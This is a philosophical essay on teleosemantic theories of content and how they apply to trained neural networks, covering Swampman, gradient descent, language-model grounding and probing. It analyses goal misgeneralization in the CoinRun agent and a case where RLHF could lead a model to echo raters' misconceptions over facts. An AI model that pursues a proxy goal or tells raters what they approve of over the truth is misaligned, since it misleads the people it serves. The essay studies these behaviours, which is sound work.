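In *Learning and Selection*, Kingsbury (2008) claims that a process can give things functions only if it involves repeated cycles of copying, in which some items produce more copies than others because of how they interact with their surroundings. Waves on a beach wear away the softer rocks and leave the harder ones, but the hardness isn't there *for* resisting the waves. Kingsbury calls this mere sorting. She argues that the distinction matters for learning because connections between neurons, unlike animals, don't have offspring.

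Some learning may pass this test. A pigeon that gets food by pecking a button pecks it more often, and perhaps each peck is in some sense a descendant of the earlier ones. Kingsbury also considers a gardener who tries out hypotheses about growing tomatoes, drops the failures and modifies the successes. Even here, the hypothesis the gardener finally believes survives but has no descendants. Many beliefs do not come from trial and error, since someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France, for example, may never have considered any other city.

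Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, rejects the requirement of copying. On his theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction *or* its differential retention in a population. Differential retention occurs when some things last longer than others because of what they do. Garson's main argument is that selected functions are attractive because they help explain why a trait exists and allow for malfunction. Both points hold for the connection in the rat's brain, which is there because it led to food and could stop working. He argues that it is arbitrary to require copying if it adds nothing to either explanation.

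Garson excludes the rocks by defining a population as a group of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Neural connections compete, whereas a rock usually erodes at the same rate whatever happens to its neighbours. Garson and Papineau add that selection among neurons can be cumulative. In zebrafish, a nerve fibre from the eye that wins a site in the brain can grow new branches and compete for more. But they hesitate to require cumulative selection, because the dark wings of peppered moths seem to have the function of camouflage without a long series of improvements.

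Several critics have attacked the appeal to populations. One difficulty is that a hard rock may shelter a softer one from the waves or grind it down, yet its hardness has no function. Garson needs a narrower account of which interactions count.

Addictive drugs such as cocaine cause a release of dopamine whether or not they benefit the user, and so strengthen the connections that led to taking them. Garson and Papineau think that these connections acquire the function of making the user seek the drug. Since the learning system did not evolve to produce such behaviour, they conclude that selection within a lifetime can create functions by itself.

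A critic can use a similar example against Garson's theory. If part of the brain evolved to restrain harmful impulses, and drug rewards reshape it so that it encourages them, then encouraging them fulfils a function that came from reward and defeats one that came from evolution. Garson counts both as functions in the same sense, so his theory implies that the same effect is both proper functioning and malfunction. A teleosemanticist who adopts the theory would have to say which of the two functions fixes content.

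Millikan can avoid this dispute, because her derived functions don't require learning to be a kind of selection. Animals evolved learning mechanisms whose function is to adapt them to whatever surroundings they meet. What these mechanisms produce derives its function from them, just as a chameleon's new colour derives its function from the mechanism that changes its skin.

Garson and Papineau themselves use derived functions for classical conditioning, as when a dog repeatedly hears a bell before its food arrives. The neurons for the bell and the food become connected because they fire together, so the connection isn't selected for its effects. It can still represent that food follows the bell, because the mechanism that formed it evolved to register such regularities. Garson and Papineau concede that derived functions would give the same results as their own proposal in all the familiar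 cases, but Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that they still underrate derived functions. Both approaches supply a function in the case of the rat that learned to eat red things, so the problem of novel contents doesn't depend on whether copying is necessary.

### Quarks and tomorrow

Reward could help shape a concept of berries, but it is hard to see how it could select a concept of quarks. Quarks have been present at every success and every failure, so their presence cannot explain the difference. Thoughts about tomorrow raise another problem for Neander's causal theory, because future events do not cause present thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't refute her theory, which covers only perception, but she would need some way to extend it to such thoughts.

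Millikan thinks we inherit mechanisms for recognising things of certain general kinds, such as faces and animal species. When such a mechanism starts tracking a particular face, it acquires the function of recognising that face. For things of an entirely new kind, she proposes that we try out ways of recognising them and keep those that lead to consistent judgements.

Garson and Papineau give the example of someone who takes cotton candy and fibreglass insulation to be the same stuff. He tastes some and judges that the stuff is sweet, then tastes some more and judges that it isn't. The contradiction gives him a reason to drop the concept or split it in two, even if nobody rewards him for getting it right.

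This test may extend to quarks, because physicists can check whether different experiments give consistent results even though quarks are present in every experiment. But a concept could pass the test for a long time and still refer to nothing, as phlogiston suggests.

For the concept *tomorrow*, it seems better to start with whole beliefs. A gardener who believes that it will freeze tomorrow covers her plants today, which helps if it does freeze. The concept could get its content from what it contributes to many such beliefs. Papineau makes a similar appeal to the concepts that make up beliefs.

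Kingsbury objects that functions do not combine in this way. Suppose a blade, a cog and a handle from different machines fell together by accident and formed something that could open cans. Each part would have a function, but the whole would not be for opening cans. Likewise, a belief doesn't get a function just because its concepts have functions. She allows, however, that a belief might get its *content* from the contents of its concepts without having a function of its own. This would be enough to give beliefs about tomorrow their contents, but teleosemantics would then explain those contents only indirectly.

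### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. His friends notice nothing unusual when they talk to this Swampman. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so his parts have no selected functions. Standard teleosemantic theories therefore imply that he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions.

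Many people find this hard to accept, partly because of consciousness. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman has the same experience of red as Davidson. It then presumably seems to Swampman that something is red, and this looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that experience depends only on the present state of the brain. Neander and Papineau instead hold that a creature could be conscious without representing anything.

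Millikan and Neander reply that Swampman has no beliefs, though it is natural to think he does. In 1700 people could easily suppose that water might exist without hydrogen, but chemists later showed that it couldn't. Similarly, a history of selection may be part of what makes something a belief. Neander adds that anything in nature as intricately organised as an eye has a history of selection, so we habitually infer functions from appearances, and this habit misleads us about Swampman.

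The comparison with water is imperfect, because chemical tests can distinguish water from a lookalike liquid, whereas no test of Swampman's present state could distinguish him from Davidson. But a perfect duplicate of someone's daughter would pass every such test without being that person's daughter. Biology also recognises kinds that depend on history, such as offspring and species. The question is whether having a belief is more like being a daughter or more like being able to dissolve salt. People who think that beliefs explain what we do now tend to favour the second answer.

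Papineau is willing to grant that Swampman would have thoughts, but says teleosemantics describes what thoughts are in the actual world, where there is no Swampman. Schulte objects that this gives up the aim of reducing content to something simpler. If a creature could have thoughts without any history of selection, having a thought can't consist in having such a history. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, also argues that dismissing Swampman as fictitious does not work, because the objection can be made without a fictitious creature.

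Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first but holds that Swampman can acquire them by interacting with his surroundings and getting feedback (Landau and Keren 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*).

How soon Swampman can acquire contents depends on what feedback must do to give a connection a function. Suppose his brain already associates a certain light with food at a strength of 1. When food first follows the light, the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a change of 0.25 × (1 − 1), which is zero. He learns nothing, because the food was no surprise. But the food does maintain the association, since without it the strength would have fallen to 0.75. If maintaining a connection is enough to give it a function, Swampman can begin to acquire contents with his first few meals. If feedback has to build or strengthen the connection, one that works perfectly from the start will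 never acquire a function.

Feedback also applies more easily to some states than to others. Swampman will seem to remember Davidson's childhood, but nothing in his own life will have reinforced these apparent memories for matching it. They could get their contents only from concepts he uses successfully elsewhere.

### Functions that do not depend on history

Nanay changes the theory of function so that Swampman's states have content as soon as he exists. On this theory, a trait has the function of doing X, roughly, if doing X would contribute to the organism's fitness. Nanay applies this to the states that guide action most directly. Such a state represents that *p* if carrying the information that *p* would contribute to fitness, regardless of the state's history.

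Many things would contribute to fitness, which is a problem for Nanay's theory. A frog would do even better, for example, if its signal indicated only uninfected food. Unless Nanay restricts which possibilities count, his theory seems to make contents too specific, just as critics say Millikan's does.

Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, which include survival, development, reproduction and helping others, especially relatives. On his account, a sensory state represents that *p* if the system that produces it has the function of making it carry the information that *p*, and if the state can guide behaviour with respect to *p*. Whether a contribution is regular depends on a population, which may include past members. His account therefore relies less on history than Millikan's does but doesn't eliminate it. He also has to say which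 population Swampman belongs to, since Swampman resembles human beings but isn't descended from any.

Both proposals also give up the explanatory role that made selected functions attractive. The rat's connection exists because it led to food, and its selected function captures that fact. A function that depended only on what the connection would do for the rat from now on would not explain why the connection is there.

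## What the internal features of trained networks represent

An artificial neural network starts out useless, with random connection weights, and gains its abilities through a long history of training, unlike Swampman's brain, which works well from the start but has no history. Several philosophers have recently argued that a network's training history can give its internal states functions and, with them, content.

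### How training works

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a network as layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a numerical weight, and each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes a result to the next layer. The units' values at a given moment are the network's activations. Researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in these activations, and often say that a feature represents something, such as a city or an error in computer code.

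Training usually relies on gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the network does on an example, and the procedure moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L:

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises, and η sets the size of the step.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule, by which the rat learned about the light and the tone, is a simple case of this. Each cue's strength is a weight, and the loss is half the squared difference between the actual and predicted reward. Large networks have billions of weights, but training changes them on the same principle.

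In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The loss falls as the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Engineers can also train a network with rewards, which makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected.

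### Whether gradient descent is selection

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to satisfy a teleosemantic theory. Traits that raise fitness tend to persist, and so do arrangements of weights that lower the loss, so they take an arrangement's function to be its role in lowering the loss. They note that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights only in directions that should reduce error. They consider this difference irrelevant because both processes set a goal and distinguish normal from abnormal ways of pursuing it.

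The main difficulty in treating gradient descent as a form of selection is probably the lack of competing variants, not randomness. In natural selection, some variants do better than others and are copied, but gradient descent adjusts a single network. Kingsbury's requirement of repeated copying would therefore exclude it. Garson requires only that some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do, but a weight still exists after training changes it. The nearest thing to survival is that a weight keeps its value. Many training procedures shrink all the weights slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if updates that reduce the network's error keep restoring it. The weights also affect one another because they respond to the same error, just as the strength of a light limits that of a tone in conditioning.

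Training also differs from natural selection in how the past explains the result. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. A weight, however, can take a new value that has never done anything useful, because the gradient measures how the loss would change if the weight were slightly different. Still, over millions of steps, a weight tends to settle near a value because the network's errors were small when it had roughly that value, so what the weight did in the past does explain its value.

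A teleosemanticist may not need to call training "selection". Shea counts learning from feedback as a separate source of functions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) cite him for the view that learning may be enough for functions, and add that engineers choose among designs, as they do with other artefacts. On Millikan's theory, a network could derive its functions from the training procedure, whose own function is to produce networks with a low loss.

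These arguments concern the weights, which persist while activations change with each input. But a new activation could get its content the way a new bee dance does, from a rule that explains earlier successes.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns a reward only for reaching the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

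In a similar experiment reported in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got the coin in 59.13% of levels when it was moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, a high rate because agents often hit the coin by accident on their way to the end. The small difference may reflect only the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent can also learn to find coins anywhere in a level if the training levels place them anywhere in the last fifth.

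Moving the coin in 2% of the levels only slightly reduces the average reward of an agent that ignores it. Suppose that such an agent hits the coin by accident in 55.5% of those levels and never fails otherwise. It then misses about 0.9% of all coins (44.5% of 2%), and its average reward is 9.91 instead of 10. That small loss gives training a way to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, as the separate trials did for the light and the tone.

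To compare the theories, imagine a simplified agent from the original training. It has a feature that becomes active when the end wall comes into view, with or without a coin, and steers the agent towards the wall. In a test level, the coin is behind the agent and the feature is active.

| Theory | What the feature represents | In the test level |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan, Papineau | Coin ahead | False |
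| Shea | Coin ahead | False |
| Neander | End wall ahead | True |
| Dretske (strict indication) | Coin, wall or both | Undetermined |
| Buckner | Coin ahead, if the agent goes on correcting its mistakes | False |

Going to the wall earned a reward only because the coin was there, so on the theories in the first two rows, the feature represents the coin. On Neander's theory, if we extend it from animals to networks, the content depends on what causes the feature. That would make the content the wall, because removing the wall would change the feature and removing the coin would not. Strict indication can't distinguish the coin from the wall, because both were always present when the feature was active during training. Millikan's theory also faces the problem it had with the frog and infected food, since the network can't tell a wall with a coin from a wall without one.

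If the agent instead trains with some of the coins moved, and its feature comes to respond to the coin wherever it is, Neander's theory also implies that the feature represents the coin. More varied training can therefore settle some disputes about content by changing what the network responds to.

The agent's behaviour similarly fits two descriptions of its goal. Langosco and colleagues say it learned to pursue the goal of moving right. But if a directive state's content is what it has the function of bringing about, and moving right was rewarded only because it led to the coin, the agent may have had the goal of getting the coin and failed to achieve it. Papineau prefers the most immediate effect, so on his view the content would be *move right*.

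### Reward and what earns it

The real agent's network had two parts, one that chose actions and another, called the critic, that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and in a comparison of 950 images it did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The two parts had therefore learned to respond to different things, even though they were trained on the same rewards.

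Reward also plays different roles in the critic and the part that chooses actions. Training adjusts the critic by comparing its estimates with the rewards that follow, so matching future reward is a plausible function for its output. A high estimate at a wall without a coin is then false, even if an earlier feature correctly represents the wall. The part that chooses actions doesn't have this function. Reward explains why it has its features, but it doesn't follow that any of them represents reward, just as a frog's signal for food needn't represent having more descendants.

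If a programmer switched off the reward but left the coin in place, a state that meant *coin ahead* could still be true, while an estimate that a reward was coming would be false.

### Text and the world

Language models learn mostly from text, so it is harder to see how their features could be about anything other than text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model learns that "Paris" occurs with "France" and "capital", which is a pattern in how people write about the world rather than in the world itself.

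Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model can refer to the world if it has causal or informational connections to things and a history that makes representing those things part of its function. They argue that text can supply the connections, because people's dealings with the world shape what they write. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because we learned about it from others, and they regard a language model as another link in such a chain. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference to things is the kind of grounding at issue, but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

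Words may be only weakly linked to the things they describe. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) observes that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign of a nearby coconut. He looks instead at structural correspondences, such as that between a model's activations for place names and the places' positions on a map. Such correspondences are too common to determine content by themselves, so he requires, as Shea does, that they help explain the model's success.

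The training determines what counts as success. Pre-training rewards a model only for giving high probabilities to the tokens that come next in its training text. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that continues "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" gives a false answer but still predicts the text correctly. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that the features of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together.

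The task of the whole system doesn't settle what each part represents. A heart helps an animal reproduce by pumping blood, and a feature might help a model predict text by representing something other than text. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models only ever learn to predict tokens, so any beliefs they have are about correlations between tokens. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy" because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

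Experiments on a small model called Othello-GPT give their reply some support. Researchers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without including the rules or any picture of the board. They trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's activations, and the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations as though a piece had changed, and the model's predictions changed to match the new board. If these features helped the model to predict moves because they matched the board, a use-based theory implies that they represent the board. The experiments don't show the same for features about Poland, because the rules of Othello fully determine which moves are legal. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention evidence that the model relies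 partly on a patchwork of rough rules.

Williams discusses a closer case, in which Merullo and colleagues found that some models get from a country to its capital by adding a vector, or list of numbers, to their activations. Adding the same vector in another context could get a model from China to Beijing or from Somalia to Mogadishu, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The models therefore use a relation among their activations, but that relation might correspond to countries and capitals or only to the words for them.

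To find out whether a model's activations represent a structure in the world or one based on words, Williams suggests adjusting them to fit one structure more closely than the other. The two sometimes differ. For example, text may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. For a pre-trained model, the better candidate for what the activations represent is the structure that improves text predictions more when the activations are adjusted to fit it. Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment by pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates, which made two models worse at naming the city's country. But they scored the answers by whether they were true, not by how probable they were, and didn't compare the map with a structure based on words.

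More recent studies trace how features affect one another inside larger models. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work from 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. The same core features became active whether a concept was expressed in English, French or Chinese, and separate parts of the network translated it into each language. This counts against identifying such a feature's content with the statistics of any one word, though the feature might still represent a pattern common to all three languages. When the model wrote poetry, features for a rhyming word became active before it wrote the line ending in that word, and these features plausibly do represent words. The studies show that the model uses the features, as a teleosemantic theory requires, but they don't show why training produced them.

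### Truth and approval

Many language models undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback after pre-training. People compare or rank a model's answers, often for honesty as well as helpfulness. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences and use its scores as rewards for the language model. Williams argues that this process can select for truth, since raters reject some answers because they are false. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise think the process gives a model the function of producing true statements. They accept the surprising consequence that a text-only model trained this way may refer to the world, while a model that has only learned to match pictures with captions does not.

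According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, this later training instead redirects the features towards human beliefs. Suppose again that the capital has moved, and that a model is in the state that leads it to answer "Warsaw".

| What the state represents | The raters have not heard of the move | The raters have heard, but nobody has updated the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw is the capital | False | False |
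| The raters believe that Warsaw is the capital | True | False |
| The answer "Warsaw" will get a high score | True | True |

A use-based theory seems to favour the raters' beliefs over the facts as the represented content. If raters are wrong about 50 of 1,000 questions, a model that always tells the truth gets their approval 950 times, while one that always agrees with them gets it 1,000 times. This differs from the frog's case because the raters' approval leads to the reward, whereas the light that reached the frog's eye did not feed it. Truth matters here only because it affects what the raters approve.

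But a model can learn to follow the raters' mistakes only if the mistakes form a pattern. If the 50 errors are random slips, the model can't predict them from the questions, and the facts explain its success almost as well as the raters' beliefs do. If the raters all share a popular misconception and the model learns to repeat it, their beliefs are a much better candidate for what the feature represents. When a program checks the answers, as it can for sums, the raters' beliefs play no part in the training. One feature of a model might therefore represent facts about arithmetic while another represents the raters' opinions about history.

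The reward itself is a weaker candidate for the content of most features, for the same reason as in CoinRun. A feature about capital cities can help a model get high scores without representing scores. Reward would be a stronger candidate if the model had a feature that varied with the quirks of the reward model, such as a preference for long answers, and used that feature to choose what to write.

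### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes that a system's function depends on what people design, deploy or use it to do, rather than on its training history. It calls this the system's deployment function. On this view, a chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it has only learned to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does to contribute to the system's deployment function.

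Hurshman objected that engineers can't give functions to components they know nothing about. The abstract offers ancient Roman concrete as a counterexample. This concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing of these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

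The proposal rests on three requirements for a theory of functions in artificial systems:

1. A component must be able to malfunction, and not merely have a different causal role.
2. A component must be able to misrepresent, which it does if it has the function of carrying certain information and fails to.
3. The functions must help to explain what researchers want to understand, which is usually how a system performs the tasks that people now use it for.

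Functions that come from training can meet the first two requirements, but according to the abstract, only deployment functions meet the third. This is an advantage when a model's present job differs from its training, but the advantage is less clear when researchers want to know why a system fails. If people used the original CoinRun agent only on levels with moved coins, its wall feature would contribute little to getting coins, so it is hard to see what deployment function the feature would have. To explain why the agent runs to the wall, we need to know where the coin was during training. Langosco and colleagues also set up the experiment to demonstrate this kind of failure, so the agent arguably did what they wanted when it missed the coin.

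People can also use a model against its makers' purpose. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to give true answers, and a propagandist uses it to find claims that readers will accept. One feature is active for statements that are true and widely believed. It helps the company by carrying information about what is true, and the propagandist by carrying information about what people believe. If Poland moves its capital unnoticed, the feature is still active for the statement that Warsaw is the capital. The feature is then wrong relative to the company's purpose but right relative to the propagandist's, even though the network and its history are the same.

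The abstract's definition counts design, deployment and use alike, so the feature seems to have both functions. Its defenders could accept this and say that a feature has content only relative to a use, as a kitchen knife can be for cutting bread and for opening parcels. That would bring the proposal close to Egan's view that we attribute content to suit a purpose. They could instead give priority to the designers' purpose, but then the feature's content would not explain the propagandist's success. The theory's main attraction was that it explained how systems perform in their current use.

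Deployment functions also depend on people's intentions, which already have content. These functions could determine what a machine's features represent without explaining how content first arose. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states have meaning independently of anyone's interpretation, and a history of training is a more promising basis for an answer. People choose the data, the loss and the rewards, but gradient descent then changes the weights in the same way whatever anyone thinks the features mean.

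## How to tell whether a network feature misrepresents

When a language model makes a mistake, researchers often suggest that it misrepresented something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks how to test such a suggestion. In one of her made-up examples, BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher proposes that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb.

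Harding holds that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform a task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, and intends them to suit followers of both Neander and Millikan. In the example, BERT's activations must carry information about parts of speech, BERT must use that information to judge grammar, and the activations must be able to misrepresent a noun as a verb.

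### What probes and interventions show

Researchers can test for information by training a probe, like the one that read the Othello board, and trying it on new inputs. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains given the activations. A probe's expected loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(Z | h). Suppose half of the words in a test are nouns and half are verbs, so that the uncertainty beforehand is one bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.4 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about the part of speech.

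*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes could reliably recover a linguistic property even when the models could not use it for their task. To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces the information about one property and leaves information about others alone. If the network uses that information, its output should get worse in the expected way.

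For example, suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular, "is" and "are" should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time, the intervention has probably disturbed something else, such as information about tense. Researchers can't check every other property, so they have to decide which ones to hold fixed.

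Neither a probe nor an intervention shows that a state is false. Baker and colleagues compare someone who sees normally with someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer at first reaches left for things on the right, but both people's visual states carry the same amount of information about where things are. An intervention might show that both people use this information, but not which of them is wrong. If a probe's output differs from the truth, the error may come from the probe rather than the network.

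Harding therefore adds a third test. Researchers shift the activations until the probes give the correct label, again without changing other properties, and check whether the output improves. If BERT then assigns a higher probability that the waltz sentence is grammatical, its original state misrepresented "waltzes".

This is a good way to test a proposed explanation, but the researchers have to supply the property, its true value and the task that defines success. Harding stipulates the task to avoid settling whether a model's states mean anything independently of human interpretation. A teleosemanticist who thinks they do needs a reason for choosing that task and property, and would look for it in the network's training.

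A common shortcut is to replace the activations for one input with those for another that differs in a single property. Harding points out that this assumes the second input's activations are accurate, so it can't establish that they are.

### Whether representation requires the possibility of error

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion and holds that a state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman intends these conditions to be sufficient, but perhaps not necessary.

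Yetman argues that accuracy and inaccuracy don't explain success and failure by themselves. Someone with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they always hold it the wrong way round, while a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will work well for someone who drives only on highways.

These examples show that a false representation need not lead to failure. But calling the second map wrong about the side streets assumes a standard of accuracy, and Yetman's four conditions don't supply one. This does little harm to Yetman's argument, since Yetman is trying to show that language models have representations and stays neutral on what they represent. The missing standard matters more to someone who wants to explain a wrong answer by a false internal state.

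*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) suggests that a network can misrepresent something when it departs from an algorithm it mostly follows. In one task it discusses, the right answer is "yes" if two pairs of pictures both match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A simple algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. Geiger and others had earlier found that a trained network implements this algorithm, although they had to look at combinations of its units to find the steps.

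Suppose another network follows the algorithm except on one mismatched pair. This pair puts the network into the state that normally occurs when a pair matches, and the network gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair as matching. But they point out that a second algorithm, with the exception written into it, would describe the network perfectly. This brings back the disjunction problem, because on the second description the state means *a matching pair or this particular mismatched one*, and the network has made no mistake.

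They suggest that the first algorithm may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct the exception. Training history can provide another reason. If the state lowered the loss when pairs matched but never for the exceptional pair, the exception doesn't help explain why the network has the state.

It is also hard to say which algorithm a network follows. Geiger and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Sutter and others that, under a few assumptions, a large enough network with the right outputs implements every algorithm for its task. The proof allows any match between the network's states and an algorithm's steps, however complicated. Without some limit on these matches, researchers could find that the same network departs from one algorithm and agrees perfectly with another.

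Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define error without appealing to history or algorithms. On their account, a state represents whatever signal a given procedure, called the readout, recovers from it. A state h, produced by an input x, misrepresents if

π(h) ≠ π̄(x),

where π(h) is the signal that the readout recovers and π̄(x) is the true signal. In one of their examples, a person sees a rope and reports a snake. The report is the readout, and it doesn't match the true category, so the person's brain state misrepresents the rope. They also require that the readout give the correct answer for at least two different signals, which excludes one that always gives the same answer.

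This makes error easy to measure once someone has chosen a readout and a set of signals. But if the only signals were *long, thin thing* and *other thing*, the same brain state could count as accurate. The definition doesn't determine which choice captures what the brain state itself represents, the question teleosemantics tries to answer.

### An invented coin feature

Imagine a network that learns to sort photographs into those with a coin and those without. There are 1,000 training photographs, and half of them show coins, all of them gold. One feature fires on 92% of the photographs with coins and 6% of the others. After training, researchers show the network 100 photographs of plain gold discs with no coins, and the feature fires on 70 of them. (The network and all its figures are invented.)

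During training, the feature carried about 0.63 bits of information about whether a photograph showed a coin, out of a possible one bit. If coins were the only gold discs in the training photographs, it carried the same amount of information about gold discs. In the table, the feature is correct if it fires when the thing it represents is present or does not fire when that thing is absent.

| What the feature represents | Correct in training | Correct on the new photographs |
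|---|---|---|
| Coin | 930 of 1,000 | 30 of 100 |
| Gold disc | 930 of 1,000 | 70 of 100 |
| Indeterminate between the two | 930 of 1,000 | No definite answer |

The feature is right more often if it represents gold discs, but that is a poor reason to prefer this reading, since an alarm can mean *danger* even if it is usually false. The fall from 92% to 70% doesn't show which reading is correct either. The lettering on coins may help set off the feature, but the new photographs may just have worse lighting.

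Training gives better evidence. If the network lowered its loss by correctly reporting coins, the feature helped because coins were present. A use-based theory then implies that the feature represents coins, by much the same reasoning as for the wall feature in CoinRun. The feature therefore misrepresents the discs, even though nothing in the network has broken.

The case is stronger if the training photographs included some discs that weren't coins. Suppose there were 40 of these and the feature fired on 28 of them. Those 28 discs would make up nearly all of its 30 false alarms in training, and on each one the feature would have raised the loss by making the network more likely to answer "coin". If the network had instead learned to describe colours and shapes, a coin would have mattered only because it was gold and round. *Gold disc* would then be a better description of what the feature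 represents, even with the same firing rates.

To apply Neander's theory, researchers could edit the photographs to change the colour, shape and lettering separately. If the feature responds to colour and shape alone, it represents gold discs and represents the new ones correctly.

Researchers could get further evidence by retraining a copy of the network on coins of many colours and on gold discs that aren't coins. If the feature stops firing at the discs and later layers keep using it as before, Buckner's theory implies that it was about coins all along. If it keeps firing at the discs and the later layers learn to check for lettering as well, it looks more like a gold-disc detector that those layers had relied on too heavily.

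But the researchers could have trained the copy to pick out gold discs of every kind instead, so they should train a second copy to do that and compare how many photographs each needs. If the first needs 200 to learn to pick out coins and the second needs 5,000 to learn its task, the original network was already closer to distinguishing coins. This still doesn't prove that the feature represented coins, because retraining may have given it new content.

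Before any retraining, researchers can also study how later layers use the feature. Suppose the network answers "coin" only when this feature and another for raised lettering are both active. The first feature then seems to indicate a gold disc, and the second helps to distinguish coins from other discs. If the first feature alone is enough to produce the answer, it more plausibly represents coins.

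Other tasks matter too. If the same feature helps the network answer questions about colour and shape, *gold disc* explains its success at all these tasks. Yetman makes a related objection to Harding, who ties each representation to one task. A map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets between any two parts of the city, not only how they made a particular journey. Someone who favours deployment functions would give more weight to the task people currently use the network for.

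It also matters whether the supposed error explains the wrong answers. Suppose the network answers "coin" for 65 of the 70 discs on which the feature fires, but for only 5 of those 70 when researchers switch the feature off. The feature is responsible for most of the mistakes, but this result fits two readings. The feature may falsely represent a coin, or it may correctly represent a gold disc while the later layers wrongly treat every gold disc as a coin.

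To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to change the network's information about coins without changing its information about gold discs. They can't do this with a single feature that is either on or off, but they may be able to with a larger pattern of activations. If correcting only the information about coins corrects the answer, the network has a separate state for coins, and that state was false. If no intervention can separate the two properties, and they always occurred together in training, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. A use-based theorist can still say that they represent coins, because the loss depended on coins.

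### Other explanations of an apparent error

A gold disc could lead to a wrong answer, or to a report that the network has misrepresented something, in several ways.

| Case | What happens with a gold disc | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting feature | A feature that means *coin* fires | Examine the training, then see whether correcting the feature corrects the answer |
| Mislabelled feature | A feature that means *gold disc* fires, but researchers have labelled it "coin" | Test the label on a wide range of images |
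| Faulty probe | The network correctly registers that there is no coin, but the probe reports one | Try other probes and new images |
| Correct feature that the network ignores | The coin feature stays silent, but the network answers "coin" | See whether changing the feature changes any answers |
| False output from an accurate state | Later layers use an accurate state but still produce the answer "coin" | See whether changing the later layers corrects the answer |

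Some of these cases overlap. If the invented feature represents gold discs, then researchers who called it a coin feature have mislabelled it, and the network's answer is also false even though the feature is accurate.

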